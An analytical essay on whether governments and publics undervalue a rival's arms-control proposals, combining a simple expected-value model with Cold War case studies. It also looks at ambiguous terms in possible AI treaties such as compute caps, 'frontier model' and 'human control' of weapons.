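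### A test that separates inference from bias

Critics in the same 1979 programme raised two different kinds of objection to SALT II. Some said that its terms would leave the United States strategically inferior, while another said that the Soviets had cheated on nearly all of 27 earlier summit agreements. The first objection would apply even if everyone obeyed the treaty, whereas the second is about compliance.

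Let V be the value of a treaty to the home side if both sides comply, L its value if the rival cheats, and c the chance that the rival complies. The treaty's expected value is

cV + (1 − c)L

V depends on the text and on facts about the world, such as how many missiles each side has. A reader who fully understands what the terms would do can't learn anything more about V from the sponsor's name, so if the name still changes their estimate of V, that change is bias. A reader who judges the terms to be better because their own president signed them shows the same bias.

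However, the proposing state's name may reasonably change the estimated chance of compliance, c. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 with compliance (V) and −10 without it (L). If a reader puts c at 0.9 when their own government sponsors the text, they value the treaty at 8. If they lower c to 0.7 for a rival's text, the value falls by half, to 4, without any bias about the treaty's terms.

A survey can apply the test by asking about V and c separately. Malhotra and Ginges came close when they asked Israelis whether an agreement would be good for Israel and, in a separate question, whether the parties would carry it out. To measure V more precisely, the first question could ask how good the agreement would be if both sides kept it in full.

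Doubt about a rival's compliance is not by itself a reason to value its draft less than one's own, because the rival has to comply with the treaty whoever drafted it. If the Soviet Union cheats on treaties in general, an American draft should be valued less too. A lower c for the Soviet draft in particular is justified only if drafting a treaty is linked to cheating on it. The Soviet Union might have written in a loophole, which would lower c, or it might be more willing to obey rules it chose itself, which would raise c.

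The condition that the reader fully understands the terms is also hard to meet. In *The Selling of SALT*, Christman called SALT II perhaps the most technical international agreement the American government had ever entered into, and thought that even a careful reading did little to clarify it. Few voters could estimate V for such a treaty on their own, so it made sense for them to consider who supported it. Malhotra and Ginges accept that other people's support is reasonable evidence when a proposal's value is uncertain.

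Even an expert who understands a proposal's terms may lack information that the proposer has. For example, a state might propose that each side scrap 100 missiles of the same type after discovering that its own no longer work. The terms would be clear but wouldn't mention the defect. The offer itself would be a clue to it, so an expert who became suspicious would not be showing bias.

The street survey on the Reagan and Gorbachev plan therefore doesn't show that its respondents were unreasonable, since they could hardly have worked out V for themselves. Under the model, it was reasonable for them to mark the plan down on hearing Gorbachev's name only if they thought that American and Soviet interests mostly conflicted. Many Americans in the 1980s probably did think so. The unnamed analysts were also not a perfectly neutral baseline, since people may expect analysts to write balanced plans.

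A person can also reason correctly from a mistaken belief. Under the model, someone who thinks that Moscow and Washington agree on nothing is justified in applying a steep discount, although the belief itself is wrong. Malhotra and Ginges call the fixed-pie belief a bias when it persists even though both sides could gain. A researcher could ask people for their own estimates of b, h, r and n to see whether their discount is larger than those estimates support. Judging whether the estimates are sensible would also require evidence about the two countries' actual interests.

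### Psychological explanations

If some of the discount is bias, the mechanism matters, because different mechanisms would respond to different remedies. Psychologists have proposed at least four.

People who hold the fixed-pie belief mark a plan down because they think the rival gains from it. If so, it should matter little whether the rival wrote the plan or merely likes it, and a plan should become more attractive when the rival rejects it. In the left-hand column of the model, a deal the rival turns down has a 0.8 chance of being good for the home side. Malhotra and Ginges's results weigh against the first prediction, while *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* supports the second.

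Loss aversion makes each side in a negotiation see its own concessions as larger than the ones it receives. Bland and Ross describe how this can happen even with a ceasefire, where the stronger party feels it has given up the chance to dictate terms and the weaker party feels it has accepted humiliation, so each may think it conceded more.

But loss aversion can't easily explain the result of an attribution experiment. Both versions of the proposal have the same text and so involve the same losses, which should lower both ratings equally. Loss aversion could produce a gap only if the proposer's name changed what people count as a loss. For example, they might see a cut in their own missiles as a sensible saving when their president suggests it and as a surrender when a rival does. Loss aversion therefore better explains why compromises disappoint people in general than why a rival's compromises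 disappoint them more.

People may also find a concession less appealing once it is available and come to prefer those still withheld. This would explain the Stanford students' reaction to the divestment plan.

This reaction is easy to confuse with a reasonable inference. If a rival could have offered plan A or plan B and chose A, then A probably suits the rival better, and a careful negotiator would become more interested in B. An experiment could separate the two by using a coin toss to decide which plan the rival offers. The offer would then carry no information about the rival's preferences, so any remaining fall in the offered plan's rating would have to come from wanting what was withheld.

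The fourth explanation is that people read ambiguous terms differently depending on who wrote them. An American might take "a reduction in forces" to mean old tanks if the Soviets proposed it and front-line divisions if the United States did. Two readers can then disagree about a text without realising they are judging different plans. They may not notice because, in Bland and Ross's account of naive realism, people tend to treat their own interpretation as fact and blame disagreement on the other person's self-interest or hostility.

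If people discount a rival's proposal because its wording is ambiguous, those who see different names for the proposer should give different answers when asked what a phrase in it means. Maoz and colleagues explored this explanation in their third study. Ambiguity is probably not the whole cause, though, because in their work people still discounted a rival's plan when it was detailed.

Readers can reasonably interpret a phrase in light of who wrote it, because someone's past use of a word is good evidence of what they mean by it. Readers are biased if they assume the worst of a rival's wording without such evidence, or give their own side the benefit of every doubt.

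### Vague terms in AI proposals

Many terms in AI proposals are ambiguous. A treaty to "limit compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, might cap the number of advanced chips a country owns or the amount of calculation used to train any single system. A cap on chips would place a heavier burden on the country with more chips, while a cap on single training runs might affect both countries' leading laboratories about equally.

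Suppose a treaty's wording could mean either a cap on chips, which an American reader values at −5, or a cap on single training runs, which the reader values at +5. If China sponsors the treaty, the reader sees a 70% chance that it means chips and values it at −2. If the United States sponsors it, the reader puts that chance at 30% and values it at +2. This gap of 4 could be entirely reasonable. But if the wording clearly specifies single training runs, the reader should value the terms at +5 whoever sponsors them. An experiment could therefore vary both the sponsor and the precision of the wording, and ask participants how good the treaty would be if both sides kept it. Any gap that remained with the precise wording would be much harder to justify.

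Even with the vague version, the reasonable part of the gap depends on the drafter's interpretation prevailing. China could also argue for the chip cap after signing an American draft. The drafter has some advantage, because lawyers may consult a treaty's drafting history when its wording is unclear. But a reader who expects all sides to dispute the meaning of "compute" has little reason to care who drafted the text.

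The term "frontier model" raises a similar problem. It could mean any system trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, say 10²⁶ operations, or the most capable systems at any given time. Under the second definition, the rules always fall most heavily on whoever is ahead, so an American official would have reason to ask which definition a Chinese draft used. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American drafters had chosen a fixed threshold that their own companies had already passed, so that it would mainly hinder those catching up.

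"Human control" of a weapon might require a person to approve each strike, to choose the targets in advance, or only to be able to switch the system off, so two governments could endorse the phrase without changing their weapons. Bland and Ross observed something similar in discussions of Jerusalem. Moderates on both sides accepted that East Jerusalem would be the capital of a Palestinian state, but they quickly found they were far apart when they discussed who could reach the holy sites and under what security. An official who objects to "human control" as too vague should also object to it in their own government's drafts, and one who objects only when the rival uses it is probably reacting to the rival.

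More precise wording would not remove every honest doubt, because much of what matters about AI is secret. A state might propose a cap on training compute because its laboratories have found a way to build equally capable systems with less of it. Like a state that offers to scrap missiles that no longer work, it would be giving up little, and its rivals could not learn this from even a precise definition of "compute".

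## How did governments answer their rival's arms-control proposals in the Cold War?

Governments usually refused their rival's proposals or accepted only the parts that suited them. In five of the best-known cases, the terms alone gave the other government enough reason to refuse. The proposer's identity seems to have affected how officials talked about a plan more than whether they accepted it.

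The evidence consists of official records and the behaviour of states, and far more of it comes from Washington than from Moscow. The two governments did not propose identical texts in any of the five cases. They came closest in 1955 and in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, when each backed similar terms at different times.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-plan, 1946

Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. The plan would have given an international authority control of fissionable materials and the right to send inspectors into any country. No government could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were working.

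Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls separately. His proposal also kept the veto.

Moscow publicly objected that Baruch's plan violated national sovereignty, and Washington objected that Gromyko's plan contained no real inspection. Both governments also had reasons they did not make public. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and foreign inspectors would have discovered the programme. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

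The terms explain both refusals well. Under Baruch's schedule, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors before the United States gave up its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, in exchange for a Soviet promise. Any government would want the controls first if it had bombs and the ban first if it didn't. The Soviet Union could also expect the other members to outvote it in the new authority. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

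### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

In June 1954 Britain and France proposed a plan for disarmament in stages. The Soviet Union rejected the plan at first, but on 30 September it announced that it would accept the plan as the basis for a treaty. The sponsors and their text were the same both times, so a government can reverse its answer for reasons unrelated to who made the proposal.

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union went further, in a United Nations subcommittee whose other members were the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Its plan adopted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also adopted the Anglo-French idea that the ban on nuclear weapons should begin only after states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. For inspection, it proposed control posts at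 ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of an army massing for attack. The plan also contained older Soviet demands, including an end to nuclear tests and the closure of foreign bases.

The American delegate said he was gratified that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas, and his French colleague, Jules Moch, said it all looked too good to be true. In *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting*, on 29 August, Eisenhower (1955) said he was sure that the subcommittee could produce practical results. Eight days later the United States placed a "reservation" on its own earlier positions, including some that the Soviet Union had just accepted. The reservation covered conventional cuts, the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons, and the stages of disarmament. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to lift it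 by December. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he called the reservation clumsy and damaging to the United States in the Cold War.

The fixed-pie belief could explain why a government would withdraw its own proposals after its rival accepted them. By Congressman Spence's reasoning, Soviet acceptance would itself be evidence that the terms were bad for America. Washington might also have made proposals it never wanted, expecting the Soviets to refuse them. Or it might have wanted them at first and changed its mind as weapons changed.

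The timing is evidence against the fixed-pie explanation. In June 1954, almost a year before the Soviet plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) told the secretary of defense that any disarmament agreement with Moscow would probably harm American security, citing "the entire pattern of past Soviet conduct". After a meeting in February 1955, Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen to review disarmament policy. Stassen had been working on the question for weeks when the Soviet Union made its proposal, and he reported 16 days later, on 26 May. His first main point was that the United States should stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). Soviet acceptance may still have hurried the change, because the terms could now become a binding treaty.

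Other governments' reactions also suggest that the proposal's Soviet origin was not the main obstacle. Britain and France, like the United States, regarded the Soviet Union as a rival, but they were less hostile to its proposal to ban the bomb. At the Geneva summit in July, the American delegation wanted to keep the proposal out of the leaders' joint instructions to their foreign ministers, while Britain and France said they could not oppose including it. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council afterwards that the Americans had managed to keep it out without public notice, and that they now had time to prepare public opinion for their opposition to a ban.

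Washington was reluctant about substantial disarmament itself, not only the Soviet text. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Dulles recorded a private dinner on 30 December at which Stassen told him that any substantial disarmament would be against the American interest. Stassen's group preferred to stabilise forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could rearm more quickly than the United States. Dulles replied that if this was really the American position, they would have to think hard about how to present it in public.

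Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, draws a similar conclusion from declassified American documents. He argues that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not want a treaty. He uses two models from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would rather disarm together than race, but each fears that the other will cheat. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the race, so reassurance can't produce a deal. Evangelista thinks the 1955 talks were Deadlock. He therefore doubts explanations based on individuals' cognitive barriers, which would include reactive devaluation, and puts more weight on domestic coalitions that favoured arming.

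His argument leaves open why Washington preferred to stay armed. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum shows that distrust of Moscow was part of the reason. But the Chiefs expected harm from any agreement with the Soviet Union, even one that Americans had drafted. Distrust of the Soviet Union as a treaty partner can explain that expectation without a sponsor effect.

The West also had sound reasons to object to the Soviet plan. It had first proposed its troop ceilings in 1952, when Truman and Stalin were still in power. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times the Soviet number. With stocks that large, a government could hide enough bombs to threaten a disarmed rival, and the Soviet Union conceded in its plan that inspectors might not detect secret production. The plan, proposed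 only days after West Germany joined NATO, would also have closed foreign bases and so pushed American forces out of Europe.

The Soviet Union did not stand by its plan either. In a United Nations (1956) record, the British delegate said that Moscow had since stopped linking nuclear to conventional disarmament and no longer insisted that large-scale disarmament wait for political settlements, but that its position on control still fell short of what the West wanted. Prejudice against a foreign sponsor cannot explain why each government was changing its view of its own text as well as its rival's.

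### Open Skies, 1955

Eisenhower surprised the Geneva summit on 21 July by proposing that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said his government would study the idea. But in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower recalled that the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told him at the buffet that the proposal was impractical and mainly propaganda.

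Khrushchev asked Eisenhower to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead of his own. Eisenhower said he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev didn't reply. The next day Khrushchev complained about people who made proposals they knew others would reject. Eisenhower challenged Khrushchev to accept the American plan, and Khrushchev assured him the remark wasn't about him.

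The Soviet Union had a good reason to refuse. It kept its military sites secret, while anyone could learn a great deal about American ones from published maps and newspapers, so the United States would have learned far more from mutual photography. The United States badly wanted those pictures and was already developing the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956. Khrushchev's stated objection, that the plan did nothing to reduce arms, was also true. Eisenhower answered that it would ease tensions and so make reductions possible later.

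The American senator William Knowland also disliked the plan, imagining hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs while supposedly taking photographs. His own president had proposed it, which again suggests that the objections were to the plan's terms.

Khrushchev called the plan propaganda, but American motives appear to have been mixed. Dulles urged his colleagues to treat the plan seriously, send Moscow the details and not berate the Soviets for at least a month. Lodge had written to Stassen in August that the proposal had won the United States an unprecedented advantage (*Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*). He wanted to keep attention on it, stop the Russians from changing the subject, and obtain a General Assembly resolution that states could ignore only "at the price of world condemnation". He also hoped that this pressure would bring Moscow to agree.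 In December the Assembly voted 56 to 7 for a resolution that gave the plan priority.

Eisenhower thought the Soviet control posts impractical because they would need so many inspectors. But by December Stassen's own plan called for 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers, far more than Lodge had expected. This looks like a sponsor effect, since American officials may have noticed the flaw more readily in a Soviet plan than in their own. However, Eisenhower judged the Soviet plan and Stassen's staff produced the later one, so the Americans may simply have disagreed among themselves.

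In 1992 Russia signed the Open Skies Treaty with NATO members and other former communist states. By then satellites could photograph most installations, so a government that accepted observation flights revealed much less than it would have before satellites.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium and abolition plan, 1985–86

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could reliably verify a ban, and that America had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In July 1986, according to the Arms Control Association, Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov let an American environmental group install seismic stations around the Soviet test site, but the United States kept testing.

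Verification was therefore probably not the deciding reason. Gorbachev's sponsorship wasn't either, because Reagan had shelved talks on a comprehensive test ban in 1982, three years before the moratorium. In 1992 Congress voted to end American testing in response to the Soviet and Russian moratorium. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so both the rival and the military need for tests had changed.

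The abolition plan of January 1986 was much broader. In its first stage, over five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up tactical weapons and testing. Between 1995 and the end of 1999, they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also required a ban on space weapons, which would have ended Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, partly in space.

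Some of the drafters of the Soviet Union's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons saw almost no chance that the United States would accept it, but they expected it to bring propaganda points and a strong negotiating position. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) reports this, drawing on an account by Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional weapons. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. He thought it might appeal to Reagan, and by adopting it he also trapped his own generals into supporting deep cuts. American officials who called the plan propaganda were therefore right about some of its drafters, but not about Gorbachev.

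Officials in Washington debated three replies. They could keep their existing position and dismiss the plan as old propaganda, respond in general terms while concentrating on the first stage, or answer with a detailed plan of their own. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the first option, calling the plan "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas" and an attempt to kill SDI. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought Gorbachev was using Reagan's dream of a nuclear-free world as bait. Secretary of State George Shultz favoured a detailed American plan but accepted the second option at the decisive meeting.

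These officials rarely objected to the plan only because it was Soviet. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons a disaster and a delusion. He was criticizing the president's version of that goal, which he thought Gorbachev had picked up. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher strongly opposed abolition because Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl supported the goal.

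The closest thing to a test of whether the proposer's identity mattered came later that spring, when Jack Matlock, the senior Soviet expert on the National Security Council staff, sketched a comprehensive American proposal to eliminate nuclear weapons. He listed the benefits of putting Reagan's name on such a plan but warned that it might be impossible to overcome bureaucratic objections to its parts. The archive's files contain no sign that his superior approved it. If Matlock was right, many of the officials who resisted Gorbachev's plan would have resisted a similar one from Reagan.

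Reagan's reply of 22 February called the Soviet ideas "significant and positive" but took up little beyond those on medium-range missiles. He also told his negotiators in Geneva to refuse to discuss the plan's later stages. The five-week delay led Gorbachev to conclude that the Americans had dismissed his plan as propaganda. In April he asked visiting congressmen why nobody would test his intentions by accepting the plan.

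The officials who planned the public response told members of the administration to treat Soviet ideas as responses to American ones and to avoid calling them "Gorbachev proposals". They evidently believed that audiences would judge the ideas partly by their author. They may have feared that Gorbachev's name would make the ideas more popular, since a popular Soviet leader could have taken credit for disarmament. The guidance doesn't show that they expected his name to make the ideas unpopular.

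### The zero option, 1981–87

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States planned to put in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. The Soviet Union refused, but six years later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which rested on the same idea. Reagan was president both times, so a change of proposer doesn't explain the reversal, though a great deal else had changed.

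| | Reagan's offer, November 1981 | First stage of Gorbachev's plan, January 1986 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet leader** | Brezhnev | Gorbachev | Gorbachev |
| **New American missiles in Europe** | None yet | In place since late 1983 | In place |
| **What would go** | Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the planned American ones | Both countries' medium-range missiles in Europe | Both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, worldwide |
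| **Inspection** | Left for negotiation | Moscow accepts on-site inspection in principle | On-site, with resident inspectors at one plant in each country |
| **Tied to limits on space weapons** | No | Yes | No |

In 1981 the United States offered to cancel a planned missile deployment in Western Europe if Moscow gave up missiles it had already deployed. Protest movements there might have stopped the American deployment anyway, and the offer left British and French nuclear weapons untouched. Moscow called it one-sided, and a government with no prejudice against American proposals could have reached the same view. The Americans who drafted the offer seem to have expected a refusal, and Grachev compared the Soviets who drafted the abolition plan with them on this point.

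American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Moscow now had something to gain from an agreement to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, because it would remove American weapons that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union still destroyed more missiles than the United States, 1,846 to 846.

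The deployments can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet leaders Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced the same missiles and didn't accept the zero option. The change came under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on arms and was much more willing to allow foreign inspectors in. He also gave up conditions one at a time, first dropping his insistence on counting British and French weapons and then, in February 1987, no longer making a missile treaty depend on limits to SDI. Because these events happened only once, nobody can say how much of the change was due to the missiles and how much to Gorbachev.

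American sponsorship may also have hurt the proposal at first. Soviet leaders might have taken the idea more seriously in 1981 if a neutral country had suggested it, but the exchange would have been just as unequal, so it is hard to believe they would have accepted. Better terms and a new leader were enough to overcome any such disadvantage.

Reagan's side grew less comfortable with the zero option once Moscow wanted it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan suggested leaving some missiles on each side, and Gorbachev complained that Reagan was backing away from his own proposal. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, opposed removing the missiles because he thought they helped deter a Soviet attack. The United States had also demanded the right to inspect suspect sites at short notice, but in August 1987, after Moscow had said it would accept very intrusive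 inspection, it asked for less. It said that a complete ban is easier to verify than a partial one, but the original demand would also have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants.

This resembles 1955, when Washington backed away from positions that Moscow had just accepted. A simpler explanation than the fixed-pie belief is that a government risks little by proposing terms it expects the other side to refuse. Once the other side agrees, officials have to work out what they would have to give up, and some of them find that they never wanted the deal. This time the president did want it, and the treaty went ahead.

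### How drafters wrote terms in their own favour

In the talks on strategic weapons, officials had good reason to read a rival's text suspiciously, even when they agreed with its language. Cameron finds that the Reagan administration began to describe its aims in terms of strategic stability only under pressure from the American campaign for a nuclear freeze and the European peace movement. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan in April 1982 that a dramatic proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels".

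The proposal that followed in May put land-based intercontinental missiles first for cuts, on the grounds that they were the most destabilising weapons. This was a reasonable view. The missiles were accurate and fast, and a government might feel pressure to fire them early because an enemy could destroy them in their silos. But by American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on these missiles and the United States only 24%. Halving these warheads on both sides would therefore have removed about 37% of the Soviet total and 12% of the American one.

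One internal Soviet study concluded that the limits Washington wanted on particular types of missile would destroy the structure of Soviet forces without affecting that of American forces. American officials privately agreed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

The administration also proposed to ban mobile land-based missiles, although its officials admitted among themselves that these were harder to destroy and so, in theory, stabilising. One complaint was that the United States had no effective way to target the Soviet ones. Soviet negotiators were just as self-interested. They tried to protect their heavy missiles and ban long-range cruise missiles, where the United States was ahead.

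Cameron attributes Washington's success in the 1991 treaty to particular terms. Moscow agreed to cut its heaviest missiles from 308 to 154. The treaty counted each American B-52 as carrying 10 long-range cruise missiles, though each bomber could carry 20. By a Soviet estimate, counting rules like this would let the United States deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380, under a nominal limit of 6,000.

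Many other scholars see the treaty as a step towards a shared idea of stability, and it produced deep cuts on both sides. But Cameron's evidence shows that Soviet negotiators were right to suspect American drafters of choosing apparently neutral principles for their effect on Soviet forces, which counts against the idea that the negotiators were merely prejudiced.

### The five cases together

In all five cases, the weapons a government had predict its answer better than who wrote the proposal. Governments without a weapon wanted to ban it, governments ahead in a technology wanted to leave it out of the agreement, and governments with secrets resisted inspection. Answers usually changed after a change in weapons or leaders. In these records, no American official praises the terms of a Soviet plan and then refuses them because they are Soviet.

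The cases are much weaker evidence that the sponsor effect was small. The effect should matter most when a proposal's terms are nearly balanced, because even a modest penalty for coming from a rival could then lead a government to refuse. Most of these proposals were far from balanced, and the governments would probably have refused them whoever made them. Proposals that suited both sides may have passed with little argument, leaving historians fewer well-known disputes to study. The records also show what officials were willing to say in meetings, and people rarely say that they dislike an idea because of who proposed it.

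Officials often took the shortcut of dismissing a rival's proposal as propaganda. Khrushchev did so within hours of hearing about Open Skies, and several of Reagan's advisers did the same with Gorbachev's plan. They had grounds for this, since both governments sometimes made offers they expected the other to refuse. But by the inference model's reasoning, an offer made for show may still have good terms, so officials had to read the terms. Eisenhower, Reagan and Gorbachev all saw that they could test an offer's sincerity by taking it up and seeing whether the sponsor backed out.

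Governments also tended to adopt a rival's idea by presenting it as their own. Reagan's advisers agreed in 1986 to "reframe the Soviet proposal in US terms". Gorbachev put a European version of Reagan's zero option into a Soviet plan before he signed an American-inspired treaty. In 1955 Lodge advised that when the Soviets were bound to raise an embarrassing subject, the United States should make its own proposal first. Such relabelling suggests that officials on both sides thought authorship mattered, at least to their publics and allies. It may also have made agreement easier, because a government that presented an idea as its own did not have to explain why it was accepting a rival's.

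## How does perceived threat change the response?

Fear of a rival can make a government either more or less willing to accept an agreement with it. A frightened government expects the rival to cheat, but it also expects a worse future without an agreement. The evidence about officials comes from the Cold War, while the more recent evidence comes from surveys of the public. These surveys suggest that people who distrust a rival often want to negotiate with it anyway.

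### Why threat pulls both ways

The formula for a treaty's expected value, cV + (1 − c)L, combines the chance that the rival complies (c), the treaty's value if it does (V) and its value if the rival cheats (L). It leaves out the alternative. Let N be the value of having no agreement. A government should then accept the treaty if

cV + (1 − c)L > N

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies and −20 if the rival cheats. If the government puts the chance of compliance at 0.7, the treaty's expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If having no deal is worth −5, the government should accept.

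Now suppose that relations get worse, and the government lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival will comply to 0.5. It also expects a cheating rival to do more harm, so it values being cheated at −30. The treaty is now worth 5 − 15 = −10. If having no deal is still worth −5, the government should refuse. But an arms race against a more dangerous rival should also look worse. If the government values that race at −15, the treaty is still the better choice.

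An official who lowers c and L out of fear but leaves N unchanged has considered only the reasons to refuse. The opposite mistake is to focus on how terrible an arms race would be without asking whether the rival would keep its word.

Threat also changes how much a rival's sponsorship damages a treaty. If learning that the rival drafted the text lowers c by 0.2, the treaty's value falls by 0.2 × (V − L). In the calm case, where being cheated is worth −20, that is a drop of 6 points, which would erase the treaty's 6-point advantage over no deal. In the tense case, where being cheated is worth −30 and the arms race −15, the drop is 8 points. The treaty was only 5 points better than no deal, so the government would refuse. The same suspicion of a draft's author can therefore matter more when relations are bad. This applies only to doubts that the drafting raises, not to general distrust of the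 rival's compliance.

### Enemy images

The calculation assumes that c changes when the rival's behaviour changes. An enemy image, meaning a settled view of another state as hostile, can keep c from changing. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) is the classic study, and it examines John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. It starts from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, accurate or not. According to Holsti, Dulles presumed that the Soviet Union was implacably hostile and took its conciliatory acts as signs of weakness or as tricks. Someone who reads a concession as weakness has a reason to press harder instead of agreeing.

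Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Moscow sincerely wants better relations, and Moscow then gives up a demand it has made for years. If a sincere government would do this with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.2, the official's belief in Moscow's sincerity should rise to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63. But if the official thinks an insincere government short of money would be just as likely to give up the demand, the concession is not evidence of sincerity, and the belief stays at 0.3.

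Either conclusion could be reasonable. But if the official has an explanation of this kind for every friendly act, the official's trust can only fall, because hostile acts lower it and friendly acts don't raise it. One way to check for this is to ask the official in advance which Soviet action would count as evidence of sincerity, since an official who can't name one isn't weighing evidence.

A rival's weakness is also a poor reason to expect it to cheat. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, and a government that needs the savings from a treaty has a motive to comply with it. An official who correctly concludes that a rival is negotiating out of weakness might therefore raise c.

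Dulles's view of the Soviet Union changed somewhat. In one discussion of an intelligence estimate, he told colleagues that Soviet intentions were doubtless still bad, but that Soviet behaviour had improved and the Soviets might eventually become more civilised. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles changed their perceptions of the Soviet Union only by 1956, three years after Stalin died and major changes began in Moscow.

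The Soviet disarmament plan of May 1955 and the Geneva summit that July both fell within those three years. The plan's terms are enough to explain why Washington refused it. But an enemy image may help explain why the Joint Chiefs had expected harm from any disarmament agreement with Moscow before they saw this plan.

Enemy images existed in both Moscow and Washington. In *Perceived Images*, the Swiss political scientist Daniel Frei (1986) studied them for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, using official statements from the previous five years and interviews with officials in both capitals. He argued that trust and mistrust are expectations about future behaviour, for which evidence is never complete, so governments fill the gaps with what they already believe. He suspected that this had contributed to many deadlocks in arms control.

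Frei believed, however, that the two governments based their policies mostly on fairly firm evidence about each other and relied on preconceptions where they lacked evidence. He also warned that he had studied governments' declarations, which suggested much less room for practical cooperation than there was. The documents he read can therefore show how each government described its adversary, but they are weaker evidence of how it would have responded to a particular offer.

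### Reassurance that persuades the wrong people

A state can try to overcome an enemy image by sending a costly signal, an action that would require too much sacrifice for a hostile state to fake, such as dismantling working equipment. Theories of such signals usually assume that the sacrifice alone makes them convincing to any observer.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested that assumption in two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs. Costly signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, whereas under the standard theory they should bring opinions closer together.

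The earlier arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the rival is sincere, and a hawk thinks there is a 0.3 chance. If both think a sincere state is four times as likely as an insincere one to make a certain gesture, the gesture raises the dove's estimate to about 0.90 and the hawk's to about 0.63, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 27. But if the hawk dismisses the gesture as weakness and stays at 0.3, the gap grows to 60 points.

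A rival that adds concessions to its proposal may therefore mostly please people who already liked the idea. Whether this is enough depends on whose consent the proposal needs. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a minority of unmoved hawks could block it even if doves became much more enthusiastic. Hawks would have less power to block an informal arrangement that a president can make alone.

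The Iran case may also exaggerate the problem. The deal had become a partisan issue in the United States, so some hawks may have rejected it out of opposition to a Democratic president as much as distrust of Iran. Americans may have less fixed opinions about a technical agreement on AI, at least until politicians start to argue about it.

### Public support for talks with Russia and China

Distrust alone does not make people refuse a deal. Many Americans wanted arms-control talks in the autumn of 2023, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before and had since suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. China was also expanding its own arsenal.

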